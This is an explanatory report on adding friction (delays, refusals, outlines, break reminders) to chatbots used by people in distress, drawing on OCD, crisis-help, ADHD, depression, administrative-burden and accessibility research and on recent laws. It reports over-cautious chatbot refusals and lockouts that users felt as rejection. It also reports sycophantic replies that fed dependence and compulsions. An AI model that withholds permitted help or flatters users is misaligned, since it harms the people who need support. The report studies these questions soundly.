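In worry postponement, people put off thinking about a worry until a set time later in the day. *Worry Postponement From the Metacognitive Perspective* describes a randomised trial in which therapists taught the method in two sessions, a week apart. For six days, patients saved their worries for a slot of no more than 30 minutes. Until then, they tried to accept that a worry was there without pursuing or fighting it. The therapists wanted to weaken the belief that worry is uncontrollable, and managing to postpone a worry is evidence against that belief.

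The trial compared these patients with people on a waiting list. This can test the treatment as a whole, but it can't separate the effects of the delay, the explanation, and the 90 minutes spent with a therapist in the first session.

Resisting reassurance is part of treating obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). People with OCD have obsessions, which are unwanted and distressing thoughts, and compulsions, which are things they do to reduce the distress, such as washing, checking or asking other people for reassurance. In *Reassurance Robots*, Barkhuff (2026) describes a cycle in which giving in to a compulsion brings temporary relief but tends to make the disorder worse, as does reassurance from relatives. The standard behavioural treatment, exposure and response prevention, is meant to break this cycle. Patients face something that triggers an obsession, then hold back from the compulsion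 until they find they can bear the anxiety without it.

A third approach, distress tolerance, is part of dialectical behaviour therapy. It teaches people to get through intense emotion without doing anything that makes matters worse. They learn things to do in the meantime, such as breathing slowly or holding something cold.

These treatments differ from a delay imposed by a chatbot. The patient agrees to the delay and knows what it is for, and a therapist can make the exercise easier if it goes badly. Because patients postpone the worry themselves, they learn that they can control it, which they would not learn from being locked out of a chatbot for half an hour. A lockout also leaves the person alone with the worry until help is available again, whereas worry postponement delays the worrying itself.

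A chatbot could imitate the treatment more closely by offering to save a worry until six o'clock and letting the person decide. There would still be no therapist involved, but the person would be practising the skill of postponing worries.

### Chatbots and compulsive reassurance

People with OCD use chatbots for reassurance. Barkhuff analysed 100 posts about AI from an OCD community on Reddit, and 31 described compulsions that involved it. People asked for reassurance, confessed things to a chatbot or had it make their decisions. One poster said Google searches also gave reassurance but never dealt with the specifics as ChatGPT did. Another thought their friends believed they were getting better, when they had just started taking their obsessive thoughts to ChatGPT.

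The second post makes a good case for friction. Friends need sleep, lose patience and notice when they have answered the same question before, which limits how much reassurance a person can get. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* refers to an old prediction that talking through computers could come to feel more intimate than meeting in person, because it removes the friction and delay of human contact. Adding friction to a chatbot would restore some of those limits. Barkhuff suggests that chatbots could decline to answer a question someone keeps repeating, or pause conversations that have gone on for hours.

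The evidence that chatbot reassurance makes OCD worse is mostly indirect and rests on what clinicians know about reassurance from people. Haciomeroglu (2020), in *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder*, surveyed 53 patients and 591 other people and found that guilt was stronger in those who sought reassurance more intensely, but guilt may be a cause of reassurance seeking as easily as a result of it. The Reddit posts are mixed. One person had felt more anxious since turning to ChatGPT and wondered if it was the cause, while another said that AI reassurance always got them out of a spiral. Barkhuff, who has OCD, coded the posts alone and reworded them to protect the posters' privacy.

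A bigger difficulty is telling a compulsion from an ordinary request for comfort. About 2.3% of Americans have OCD at some point in their lives. If chatbot users are similar, a delay for everyone would affect more than 40 people without OCD for each person with it. Most people with OCD may also be undiagnosed, according to one report that Barkhuff cites, so chatbots could not rely on users to say they have it. Even when a chatbot correctly identifies a compulsion, delaying its reply can be dangerous. One poster turned to AI during a spiral because they feared they might hurt themselves without reassurance.

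Repeated questions are a better signal for adding friction than distress is. If a student asks about the same headache for the tenth time, the first nine answers haven't worked. The chatbot can then respond without shutting the student out. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) includes a test in which a simulated user with OCD keeps asking for reassurance. A good reply gently limits the reassurance and encourages the user to tolerate some uncertainty. The chatbot could tell the student that the answer hasn't changed, that asking again is unlikely to help for long, and that the urge to ask may pass.

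Chatbots do not reliably withhold reassurance from people who seek it compulsively. Barkhuff found that one person's chatbot had stopped answering their reassurance questions, while another person's had encouraged their compulsions.

### What happens when help is harder to reach

One argument against friction is that it asks people to stop and reflect when distress may have impaired their ability to solve problems. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*, cite researchers who propose that suicidal thoughts and the accompanying emotions interfere with problem-solving. People may then avoid help because they can't work out that it is the better option. This is a theory about why people in crisis refuse help, and it doesn't measure how much of an obstacle they can manage.

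Someone in distress who gives up on a chatbot because of added friction may not look for help anywhere else. In *Mental health crises and help seeking among US adults*, 8.9% of adults reported a mental health crisis in the past year, and more than a quarter of them had not sought help. Among those who had sought help, 40% relied on family or friends and 17.5% contacted 988, the national crisis line.

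*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 202 adults who had recent mental health concerns and had used AI for emotional support. Most were already receiving clinical care, so they had other help. Their most common reason for using AI was that they did not want to burden other people. Making the chatbot less convenient would not remove that reason, so some of them would probably tell nobody instead of calling a friend.

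#### Trials that lowered the barriers

Two randomised trials tried to get more people in crisis to use a helpline or similar service. Jaroszewski and colleagues ran one on Koko, an app where people describe stressful situations and support one another. Software, with help from human moderators, identified 1,580 people whose posts suggested a crisis, and the app showed all of them a list of crisis services. It then asked half of them how likely they were to use one, and 21.8% said "very likely". Those who gave any other answer could choose from a menu of common reasons for holding back and read a short reply to each. More than half picked "I just want to chat", and 42.5% feared that someone would call the police. The reply to that fear said that calls lead to an emergency visit in less than 1% of cases.

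Several hours later, the app asked whether people had used a service. Among those who answered, 48.9% of the group that got the extra questions said they had, compared with 39.8% of the group that saw only the list, or one more person for every 11 who got the questions. But only 41% of participants answered, and the answers were self-reported. If those who didn't answer are counted as not having used a service, the figures fall to 20.5% and 16.1%. Morris also co-founded Koko.

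A Dutch trial modelled on this one was less successful. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, recruited people with severe suicidal thoughts who had taken a self-test on the helpline's website and were not very likely to call. Some received a message that addressed their own reason for not calling, with quotations from counsellors and from someone who had sought help. Others got the usual general advice. In the first group, 33.1% clicked through to the helpline, compared with 35.7% in the second, a difference that could easily be chance. The tailored message did make people say they were slightly more likely to get in touch later, but the helpline is anonymous, so the researchers couldn't check whether they did.

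Together, the trials give only modest support to the idea that correcting people's fears gets them to crisis services. They provide even less evidence about delays, because both interventions added a step. On Koko, people who answered extra questions used more services, so an added step does not always deter people. Still, Jaroszewski and colleagues sent anyone who was "very likely" to use a service straight to the list, because they thought it unethical to put even a helpful step in the way of someone already prepared to get help. The same objection would apply to a chatbot that imposes a delay on everyone.

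In the Dutch trial, both groups finished on a screen with two buttons, one to leave and one for the helpline. About a third chose the helpline, or more than a fifth if everyone who dropped out is counted as not choosing it. Normally, fewer than 10% of people who take the self-test go on to the page about contacting the helpline. The participants had volunteered, so they may have been more open to help than most visitors. But the comparison suggests that a visible button at the right moment could matter more than the wording of the message before it. In the phone experiments, the button that let people back out also had more effect than the message asking them to reconsider.

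### Seven words at a swimming pool

Ma and colleagues quote an autistic person who typed "at public pool, overwhelmed. I'm autistic. Help" to a chatbot and said that it helped. A 20-word minimum would have blocked this seven-word message. Other kinds of friction would have affected this person differently.

A short delay might have been harmless. The six-second breathing animation shown to the Danish teenagers could even have helped someone who was overwhelmed, provided that it led automatically to a reply and had no button for backing out. A longer delay would have been much worse. Joshi and Vogel's design makes users hold down a button for longer when their prompt is shorter, and a seven-word prompt would have required about 57 seconds. This would have penalised the person for being unable to say much.

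A Socratic question could have helped or made things worse. *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (2026) lists the questions that one chatbot asks to help people see a stressful situation differently. The chatbot first invites them to describe the situation in as much detail as they like. Later it has them retype a summary under the headings of trigger, thought, feeling and behaviour, then asks whether the trigger justifies the intensity of their thoughts and feelings. This may suit someone at home who is dreading a presentation, but it would have required a lot of writing from the person at the pool, who had managed seven words. The questions are also designed to change how a person interprets a situation, and if the problem was the noise and the crowd, this person needed to get away instead.

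But a question can also make things easier. "Can you get somewhere quieter?" takes one word to answer, and it contains a suggestion the person can act on without answering. Whether a question is too demanding for someone in distress depends on how much they have to write before the chatbot offers any help.

The usual referral, a crisis line number, would probably have been the least useful. The person's message doesn't mention suicide, and calling a stranger is hard for someone who is overwhelmed in a noisy place. A referral to someone nearby could have worked better. Asking who was with them might have been the most helpful response if they had come with a friend, but they would have needed something else as well if they had come alone.

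This is only one post, and the person may have calmed down anyway. A single good experience also doesn't show whether they later came to depend on the chatbot. But the possible harm from an immediate reply was small, and they reported getting exactly what they had asked for.

### Losing a chatbot, or its warmth

Some people react badly when a chatbot they rely on disappears or changes. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions that a language model had judged likely to come from teenagers. One person woke up to find the site unavailable and had a panic attack. Another could not bear to wait for access and built their own version of the platform.

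Changes in a chatbot's personality can be as upsetting as outages. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues, who compared Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each of two updates. In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced the model behind ChatGPT with GPT-5, which users found colder and less flattering. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in Replika's communities and from 20% to 33% in ChatGPT's. Some users said their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. Among posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

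These were outages and redesigns, not tests of friction. An outage comes without warning and has no known end, whereas a chatbot can show people how long a designed delay will last. A delay also leaves the chatbot unchanged, while an update may permanently remove something a person valued. The figures also describe posts rather than people. Upset users have more reason to post after an update, so the rise to 38% doesn't mean that more than a third of Replika's users were unhappy.

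Critics of friction can cite the panic attack to show how badly losing access can hurt someone, while supporters can cite it as an example of the dependence that earlier friction should have prevented. Both can be right, in which case timing matters most. Friction is safer before someone has come to rely on a chatbot every morning. After that, a sudden barrier is most likely to hurt the people it is meant to protect.

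A bad experience with a chatbot can sometimes help a person stop using it. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) summarises a post by someone who had felt addicted to AI for about a year. The chatbot then said something so disturbing that they were overcome with guilt and shame, and they saw this as a possible turning point. Designers should not try to cause such experiences, but this one shows that people in distress are not always worse off when a chatbot stops being comforting.

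Age limits are closer to designed friction than outages because companies impose them on purpose. One person in Namvarpour and colleagues' collection said that, as a minor, they could no longer use an app that had helped them manage their mental health. Others accepted limits on sexual content but objected to losing the comfort as well. Limiting one harmful kind of use would have taken less away from these teenagers than limiting access.

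Refusals are also a form of deliberate friction. When a conversation triggers a safety rule, a chatbot may say that it can't continue and give the number of a crisis line. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) collects users' reactions to these scripted messages. Some users experienced them as outright rejection, and one complaint was about having to "fight with AI to get empathy".

Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, found less agreement that refusals do harm. They asked 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals to rate examples of refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). The users gave an average of 3.6 and the professionals 4.1, both close to the midpoint. Across both groups, people expected refusals to be somewhat harmful in the first few hours (3.5) but roughly neutral in the long term (4.1). The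 examples came from news stories and Reddit, where bad experiences are over-represented, so typical refusals may be less harmful than these ratings suggest. Only 13 of the users had been refused while seeking support, so most were imagining how it would feel.

### Friction in the reply

A chatbot can create friction through the content of its replies while still answering immediately, even when the person can write very little. It might disagree, ask how someone else sees the situation, or suggest talking to a friend.

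*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports a live-chat experiment in which people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight exchanges. The researchers instructed one version of the model to treat the person's actions as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable. Another version did not simply take the person's side. The agreeable version made people less willing to act for the good of others and promoted dependence on the AI.

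Here, changing what the chatbot said affected dependence without making the chatbot harder to access. Most of the designs tested on phones and chatbots instead reduce use by making a tool less convenient. The result also fits the argument in *Tool or Companion?* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026) that warmth and excessive validation lead people to rely on chatbots emotionally and can reinforce harmful beliefs.

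The experiment is limited as evidence about people in distress, however. Participants were looking back on a dispute, and few were probably as overwhelmed as the person at the pool. A chatbot can mention the other person's side of a dispute, but someone having a panic attack may not be claiming anything it could usefully challenge. The experiment also compared two specially instructed models, so it doesn't show how much an ordinary chatbot would improve by disagreeing more.

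People in distress may want more honesty than designers expect. Participants in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey generally ranked honesty above warmth. Those who had thought about suicide in the past year also reported more reliance on AI and more replies that made harm easier. A chatbot that doesn't push back may therefore do the most harm to the people who most need it to. If someone says that everyone would be better off without them, a chatbot should not agree just to seem supportive. It can acknowledge how painful the thought is and still say it isn't true.

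#### Suggesting another person

Referring someone to another person is harder to get right than disagreeing with them. In the same survey, the more serious people's problems were, the less they wanted a chatbot to escalate to crisis services, so a referral is most likely to fail with the people it is mainly for. Escalation may still be right, since severe distress may make people refuse help that would do them good.

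Referrals often fail even when a trained counsellor makes them. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* describes a study of callers to the American suicide lifeline, in which 44% of those who received a referral then used mental health care. People's attitudes, money and the way services were organised kept the others from doing so. A chatbot that only gives a phone number will probably do no better. The referral itself distressed the woman who could not afford the therapist her chatbot recommended.

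Chatbots can refer someone to outside help without ending the conversation. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) sets out a way to code replies to people who have had suicidal thoughts and have already refused to contact anyone else. The method records separately whether a reply presses for outside help and whether it presents the chatbot as a source of support. A reply can do both, for instance by saying that the person should talk to someone but that it's okay to talk to the chatbot for now. This is less abrupt than refusing to continue, but the person could take it as permission not to seek other help.

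There is good reason for a chatbot to keep mentioning other people even when it comforts someone well. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that each good experience of emotional support from AI makes people more likely to choose AI over a person next time. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) provides some experimental evidence for this. People talked to either an AI or a human listener, and talking to the AI shifted their preferences about whom to confide in even when they had not chosen it. The AI's support was better only when people had chosen it, which is a reason not to push someone towards a listener they don't want. The AI wrote about 57 words per turn and the human listeners about 15, so some of the AI's appeal may have come from its longer replies.

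Many people stay silent to avoid being a burden, so the advice to "talk to a friend" is hard for them to follow. A chatbot could do more by asking who has been kind to them before, then offering to draft a two-line message that the friend can answer whenever they have time. The person would still have to press send, but that effort would be worthwhile because it could put them in touch with someone else.

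## What does friction cost people who struggle to start, plan or wait?

Ma and colleagues propose "beneficial friction" that would make autistic users outline a task, guided by a chatbot's questions, before the chatbot generated anything. The aim is to keep them in practice at planning. Someone who typed "help me clean the flat" might first have to say which rooms matter, how much time they have and what would count as finished.

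But some of the users studied had turned to ChatGPT because they could not start or structure a task themselves. One user with autism and ADHD wrote, "It helps me get past the road block of organizing and planning." A compulsory outline would make such users organize and plan before they could get help with doing so.

How much an outline requirement matters depends on what counts as an outline. Answering "Which room bothers you most?" is easier than filling in an empty text box, and a chatbot that asked one such question and accepted "don't know" might even help someone begin. Requiring a list of goals, limits and deadlines before helping would turn away people with task paralysis.

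A randomised trial could settle the question. Researchers would give adults who have trouble starting tasks one of three chatbots for several months: an ordinary one, one that requires them to write an outline, or one that writes the outline but gradually leaves more of it to them. The researchers would count the tasks people started and finished, and test before and after the trial how well they planned without a chatbot. The proposal would pass if the people who had to write outlines became better at planning alone and still got about as much done. The results would have to include people who gave up at the outline, because those who carried on would mostly be people who found outlining easy.

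### Why the same obstacle costs some people more

People with ADHD choose a small reward now over a larger one later more often than other people do. Across 37 comparisons covering 3,763 people, the difference was small to medium. *Psychometric properties of the Chinese version of the Quick Delay Questionnaire* gives two explanations. For people with ADHD, a reward may lose value faster as the wait for it gets longer. They may also have delay aversion, a negative emotional reaction to imposed delays that makes waiting unpleasant even if the reward keeps its value.

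*Delay and reward choice in ADHD* describes an experiment that separated wanting a reward sooner from disliking the wait. In it, 360 children and teenagers with ADHD and 112 without it chose between one point after 2 seconds and two points after 30 seconds. In one version, taking the single point also shortened the round. In the other, the round lasted just as long whichever they chose. Participants with ADHD took the single point more often than the others in both versions, but the gap was wider when doing so saved time. Both motives seemed to influence their choices.

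According to *Boredom proneness and inattention in children with and without ADHD*, people with ADHD who cannot avoid a delay may become distracted, inattentive or restless, possibly to make the wait feel shorter. This is a problem for any design that makes people wait so that they will think. In the meal experiment, the researchers expected people to spend a 30-second wait working out their own answer, but someone with delay aversion might open another tab and forget what they had asked.

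These findings do not apply to everyone with ADHD, since many people have only some of the difficulties researchers link to it. Choices between points in a laboratory may also reveal little about daily life. *Is waiting for rewards good for you?* (Bado, Salum and colleagues, 2024) found no association in a large cohort between impulsive choices and either mental health problems or how well people functioned. The experiments also can't show how many people would abandon help they needed, because a child who gives up one point loses almost nothing.

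Many designs make people do something rather than just wait, and depression can make people less willing to exert effort. *Effort-Based Decision Making in Psychopathology* (Pillny, Renz and colleagues, 2026) combined 68 studies in which people decided whether to work for a reward, for example by pressing a button many times to win more money. People with major depression were 0.28 standard deviations less willing to work than healthy people. This means the typical person with depression is less willing than about 61% of healthy people, compared with 50% if the groups were the same. The gap was larger for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, at about 0.4 standard deviations. People who were only at risk of these conditions, including some with mild depressive symptoms, did not differ from healthy people.

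The average effect of depression is modest, so many people with the diagnosis would get past a small obstacle. Results also varied considerably across the depression studies. A larger limitation is that 94 of the 115 results in the whole analysis came from physical tasks and only 19 from mental ones, while chatbot friction mostly demands thinking and writing.

In *A computational approach to understanding effort-based decision-making in depression*, Valton, Mkrtchian and colleagues (2025) studied why people with depression turn down effort. They offered each participant virtual apples 80 times, and the participant could either refuse or squeeze a handle to accept. The researchers set the required force as a share of each person's maximum grip, so a stronger grip gave no advantage. People with current or past depression, none of them on medication, accepted fewer offers than people who had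 never had depression (a difference of 0.38 standard deviations).

The researchers fitted a mathematical model to these choices and attributed the difference to a lower overall willingness to accept, regardless of effort or reward. If they are right, making an obstacle smaller may help less than removing it, because even a small request gives people another chance to refuse. But Pillny and colleagues reviewed other modelling studies and concluded that people with depression are more sensitive to effort, in which case a smaller obstacle would clearly be better. Designers can't yet rely on either explanation.

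A person's symptoms may be a better guide than their diagnosis to how friction affects them. *Major depression symptom severity associations with willingness* compared 52 people with major depression and 27 without it, and found no difference between the groups in how they weighed effort. But apathy and loss of pleasure went with less willingness to make a physical effort, while anxiety went with more willingness to make a mental one. An anxious person might therefore write long messages readily, so a 20-word minimum would not slow them down. Personality may matter too, since people who enjoy hard thinking seemed to gain more from being made to think before they saw an AI's advice.

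### Whom do small hurdles turn away?

Economists have an argument for making help a little hard to get. If claiming a benefit takes an afternoon, people who barely need it won't bother, and the money will go to those who need it more. By the same reasoning, friction in a chatbot, such as a short delay, might discourage idle use while people with a real need persisted.

Research on sludge and administrative burden tests this argument. Administrative burden is the effort it takes to learn about a public service, apply for it and keep it. *Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) examined the closure of local US Social Security Administration offices that helped people apply for disability benefits. The number of recipients nearby fell by 16%, while applications fell by only 10%. If the closures had deterred a typical mix of applicants, both numbers should have fallen by about the same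 proportion, so the closures seem to have disproportionately deterred people who would have qualified. People with moderately severe conditions and little education were affected most.

Whether a hurdle turns away the right people depends partly on what they have to do to clear it. Deshpande and Li show that when applying takes time, the economists' model holds and the hurdle deters people with less need, because time is worth most to those who could be earning good money. When applying is mentally difficult, the hurdle can have the opposite effect, because the people who find it hardest may also be those who most need the benefit. Hurdles do sometimes work as intended. Requiring people to apply for cash assistance in person has raised the share of recipients who were poor, because better-off people were less likely to make the trip.

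People use executive functions to find out what help exists, plan an application and stick with it when it becomes frustrating. *Human Capital and Administrative Burden* (Christensen, Aarøe and colleagues, 2019) argues that administrative burdens are therefore harder on people with fewer cognitive resources. Poor health can increase a person's need for help and also make that help harder to get.

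In *Health in citizen-state interactions*, Bell, Christensen and colleagues looked for this pattern among people reporting their taxes in Denmark and low-income students seeking financial aid in Oklahoma. In both places, people with attention disorders or pain found the process more burdensome. In Oklahoma, they were also less likely to receive the aid. People with several health problems fared worst, while the results for depression and anxiety were mixed. These are correlations, so other characteristics of these people could explain part of the difference.

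Naik (2025), in *Mental Health and the Targeting of Social Assistance*, separates how much people need help from how much a barrier costs them. In a simple model, a person of type θ claims a benefit when

$$v_\theta(B) > \kappa_\theta(\Lambda) + \varepsilon$$

*B* is the benefit and Λ is the barrier, which is the same for everyone. For each person, *v* is the value of the benefit, κ is how hard the barrier is to get past, and ε covers everything else that affects the decision. A barrier sorts people well if those it stops have little to gain, but badly if the people who value the benefit highly also find the barrier hard to get past.

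Naik found the second pattern in Dutch records. After a 2015 reform made social assistance harder to get and keep, the number of new claimants with poor mental health fell by 10% relative to those with good mental health. Naik estimates that the barriers were a 64% greater burden for people with poor mental health, and that they needed the money twice as much as others on the same income. Yet about 60% of eligible people in both groups claimed, so comparing take-up alone would not have revealed the problem. A chatbot company could make the same mistake if it added a delay, saw that distressed users still visited as often as everyone else, and concluded that the delay did them no particular harm.

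Halling and Bækgaard reviewed 119 articles and working papers for *Administrative Burden in Citizen-State Interactions* and found support for the claim that burdens have real consequences. But the hurdles in this research are forms, closed offices and the threat of sanctions, which are far more demanding than a six-second wait. Applying Naik's method to chatbots is also problematic because the method infers need from how strongly people respond to a larger benefit, which assumes that people choose what is good for them. That assumption is reasonable for rent money but doubtful for someone with OCD who goes to great lengths to get reassurance, because the effort may be a sign of compulsion.

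The research still gives designers reason to be careful with required outlines and minimum word counts. These take thought, so they are more likely than a short delay to stop people who came for help with thinking. A short delay mostly takes time, although it is harder on people who find waiting unpleasant.

### Friction and accessibility standards

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), are the main international standard for making websites usable by disabled people. Each rule has a level, from A (the most basic) to AAA (the most demanding), and laws that refer to WCAG usually require levels A and AA. The rules cover chatbots used in a web browser, and several apply to common kinds of friction.

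| Friction | Closest rule | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Text that disappears after 15 seconds | **Timing Adjustable (A):** people can turn off, lengthen or extend most time limits | Yes, unless the limit is essential |
| Holding down several keys to read a reply | **Keyboard (A):** everything works from a keyboard without precise timing of keystrokes | Probably |
| Moving a slider again and again | **Dragging Movements (AA):** people can do the same thing without dragging | Yes, unless dragging is essential |
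| A pop-up that suggests a pause | **Interruptions (AAA):** people can postpone or switch off interruptions, except in emergencies | Yes, but laws rarely require it |
| Writing a draft or an outline before getting a reply | **Accessible Authentication (AA):** no memory test or puzzle at login without an alternative or help | Only by analogy |
| A wait before the reply | None | Only by analogy with the rule on interruptions |

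Chen and Gero chose 15 seconds for the timed design because they judged it long enough to get the gist of a short passage. It may be too short for someone with dyslexia or someone using a screen reader. They could uncover the text again, but they would have to find their place each time. A site can meet the timing rule by warning people before time runs out and giving them at least 20 seconds to ask for more, but a 15-second period is too short for that. It could also let people lengthen the period to at least ten times the default. It would be hard to defend the time limit as essential, even though it is the point of the design, because an ordinary reply gives people the same information without one.

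The design in which people hold down the 1, 2, 9 and 0 keys takes both hands, so a person with the use of one hand may be unable to read the reply at all. Someone with a tremor, or someone who controls a computer by voice, would also struggle. The Sticky Keys setting lets people press Shift or Control and then another key in turn, but it doesn't do the same for number keys. The design probably breaks W3C's keyboard rule, because W3C's explanation of the rule mentions keys that people have to hold down for a long time. Both designs were prototypes for a small study, but a company that copied them would shut out some disabled customers.

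WCAG covers little of the mental effort that friction can involve. It limits memory tests and puzzles at login because some people can't pass them and would lose access to everything behind the login. Making people write an outline before a chatbot helps them can have the same effect, but the login rule doesn't cover it. The timing rules help people who need longer to read or respond, but not people who find it hard to wait.

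W3C also publishes non-binding advice on designing for people with cognitive and learning disabilities. It recommends limiting interruptions, keeping the number of steps in a task low and not making people rely on memory. Most designed friction goes against this advice. However, the advice also encourages designs that help people avoid mistakes, and WCAG itself requires that people making a payment or a legal commitment be able to reverse it, have it checked for errors or review it before it becomes final. So a chatbot that asks "Send this email to your landlord?" is consistent with the standards, because the question comes after the help and protects the person from a mistake that may be hard to undo.

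### Fading help instead of withholding it

Supporters of friction reasonably reply that accessibility rules cover whether someone can use a tool today, but a tool that is easy to use today may leave that person less capable next year. Effort can preserve skill, so teachers and therapists often reduce their help on purpose. A mathematics teacher may show a full solution, then one with the last step missing, then one with only the first step filled in. A therapist helping someone relearn how to make tea after a brain injury may prompt every step at first, then drop the prompts one by one.

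This is a strong argument for reducing help over time, but it supports a different design from the one Ma and colleagues propose. Teachers and therapists who gradually withdraw help start by giving a lot of it, ask for more as the person succeeds, and step back in when the person gets stuck. With a compulsory outline, people must do the most difficult part on the first day, before they have succeeded at anything, and must do just as much on a bad day as on a good one.

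A chatbot could reduce its help gradually. In the first week it might write the whole plan for cleaning a kitchen. Later it could leave the last step blank, and then ask the person which of two jobs to do first. If the person didn't answer, it would go back to giving the full plan. The hard part is knowing when to reduce the help. A therapist can see whether the person finished a task, but a chatbot may get no reply after it sends the plan, which could mean that the person has cleaned the kitchen or hasn't started.

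Rehabilitation therapists teach people with lasting memory problems to permanently use calendars and phone alarms, much as people keep wearing glasses. A chatbot should therefore reduce its help with planning only if the person's planning improves with practice.

### What tools for people with ADHD suggest

Tether 2.0, an assistant for software engineers with ADHD, comes close to requiring an outline. Shah, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) adapted it from an earlier program, as they describe in *Extending LLM-based support for software engineers with ADHD*. Its planning mode asks about a project's goals, scope and technical choices, then turns the answers into a checklist with time limits, so the assistant still breaks the work into steps. Tether also saves conversations and checklists so that someone who gets distracted can return without having to work out where they were.

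Sixteen people with relevant expertise watched a video of Tether and rated it from 1 to 5. They gave it 4.0 for breaking tasks down and 3.8 for helping people to start, but only 3.3 for sustaining focus and for finishing. They rated the risk that it would become distracting (3.2) slightly higher than the likelihood that people would adopt it (3.1). Some worried that it would be one more app to attend to, or that junior programmers would depend on it instead of learning to solve problems themselves.

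One software engineer with ADHD then used Tether for about two weeks. He found the planner most valuable and said that positive notifications got him back to work when he had lost focus. This suggests that a few questions before a plan don't always deter someone who struggles to start. But he was one person, the trial was short, and nobody measured how much work he did. He was also doing a job he already knew, so his experience may not apply to someone who is overwhelmed at a swimming pool.

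Reminders can also be a form of friction, since they interrupt people to get them to act. Deshmukh (2025), in *Toward Neurodivergent-Aware Productivity*, surveyed about 25 people with ADHD before designing an assistant for them. Several preferred quiet, adjustable prompts that responded to what they were doing over prompts at fixed times. They wanted company without judgement more than hard deadlines. One version of this is body doubling, which means working alongside another person to make it easier to start and keep going.

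Deshmukh also writes that ordinary productivity apps adapt poorly to changes in people's mental state, so people ignore the prompts or find them stressful. This fits the phone studies, in which some people postponed reminders or switched off the friction. But the evidence is weak, because Deshmukh did not compare rigid reminders with flexible ones, measure anyone's stress or record when people stopped using an app. Quieter prompts would not suit everyone, since some survey respondents complained that their existing tools were too passive. The engineer who tried Tether wanted it to interrupt him more, by telling him to return to work when he had spent too long on something unrelated.

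Some neurodivergent people already write their own instructions to get suitable answers from a chatbot, and the extra work seems to help. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken. Telling a model that the user was neurodivergent did little to stop it encouraging them to hide their traits. Adding detailed instructions on how to respond reduced this tendency by 36% in GPT-5 and 44% in Claude. But writing such instructions takes planning. A company could offer a single button for one of the tested instructions, which told the model to break tasks into manageable steps and begin with the easiest.

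## Do break reminders, time limits and "this is an AI" notices work?

The friction in today's chatbots is simpler than most of the designs researchers have tested. It consists mainly of break reminders, which suggest pausing after a certain amount of time or use, and AI disclosure notices, which tell users they are talking to a machine. Some companies and lawmakers also limit how long minors can chat. Companies and legislatures introduced these measures without publishing trials alongside them, so the most useful evidence comes from gambling and from an experiment that took chatbots away for two weeks.

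### What companies and laws require

ChatGPT began showing break reminders during long sessions on 4 August 2025. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) shows the pop-up, which reads, "You’ve been chatting a while — is this a good time for a break?" Its two buttons are labelled "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". OpenAI did not say how long a session has to last before the reminder appears, or give any results. Character.AI, a companion app, had announced a similar notice in December 2024 for people who had been chatting for an hour.

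In the phone experiments, the exit button was what worked. Neither button on ChatGPT's break reminder is a clear exit option, so the reminder is mostly a message.

Since 5 November 2025, *Notifications* (New York State Senate, 2025), a section of the state's business law, has required companies to tell every user of an AI companion that they are not communicating with a human. Companies must give this notice at the start of an interaction, though one opening notice a day is enough, and repeat it at least every three hours if the interaction continues. Companies that break the law can face penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

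California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours of continuing use that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must tell adults that the chatbot is not human only if a reasonable person would otherwise mistake it for one.

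An earlier draft of the law went further, requiring notices for all users at the start and every three hours, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It would also have made companies take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more use or rewarding people at unpredictable intervals. The final law dropped that requirement and kept a reminder. A reminder is easier to write into a statute, but it doesn't change the features that may keep people chatting.

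California has since passed a stricter law, Adam's Law. It is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT, and OpenAI supported it (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The bill text published by CalMatters (2026) limits minors by default to one hour per session and two hours a day, and requires usage reminders and periodic notices that the chatbot is an AI.

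Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system by the first interaction at the latest, unless this is obvious. It does not require repeated notices or breaks. In draft rules of December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed break reminders after two hours of continuous use and told companies not to obstruct users who wanted to leave.

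| | What triggers it | Who is covered | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT break reminder** | A long session (length not published) | ChatGPT users | In use since August 2025 |
| **New York AI notice** | Start of use, then every three hours | All users of AI companions | In force |
| **California SB 243 reminder** | Every three hours | Known minors | In force, but due for repeal |
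| **California Adam's Law limits** | One hour per session, two hours per day | Minors, or everyone if the company doesn't determine ages | Most duties start in July 2027 |
| **EU AI Act notice** | First interaction | Everyone, unless the AI is obvious | In force |

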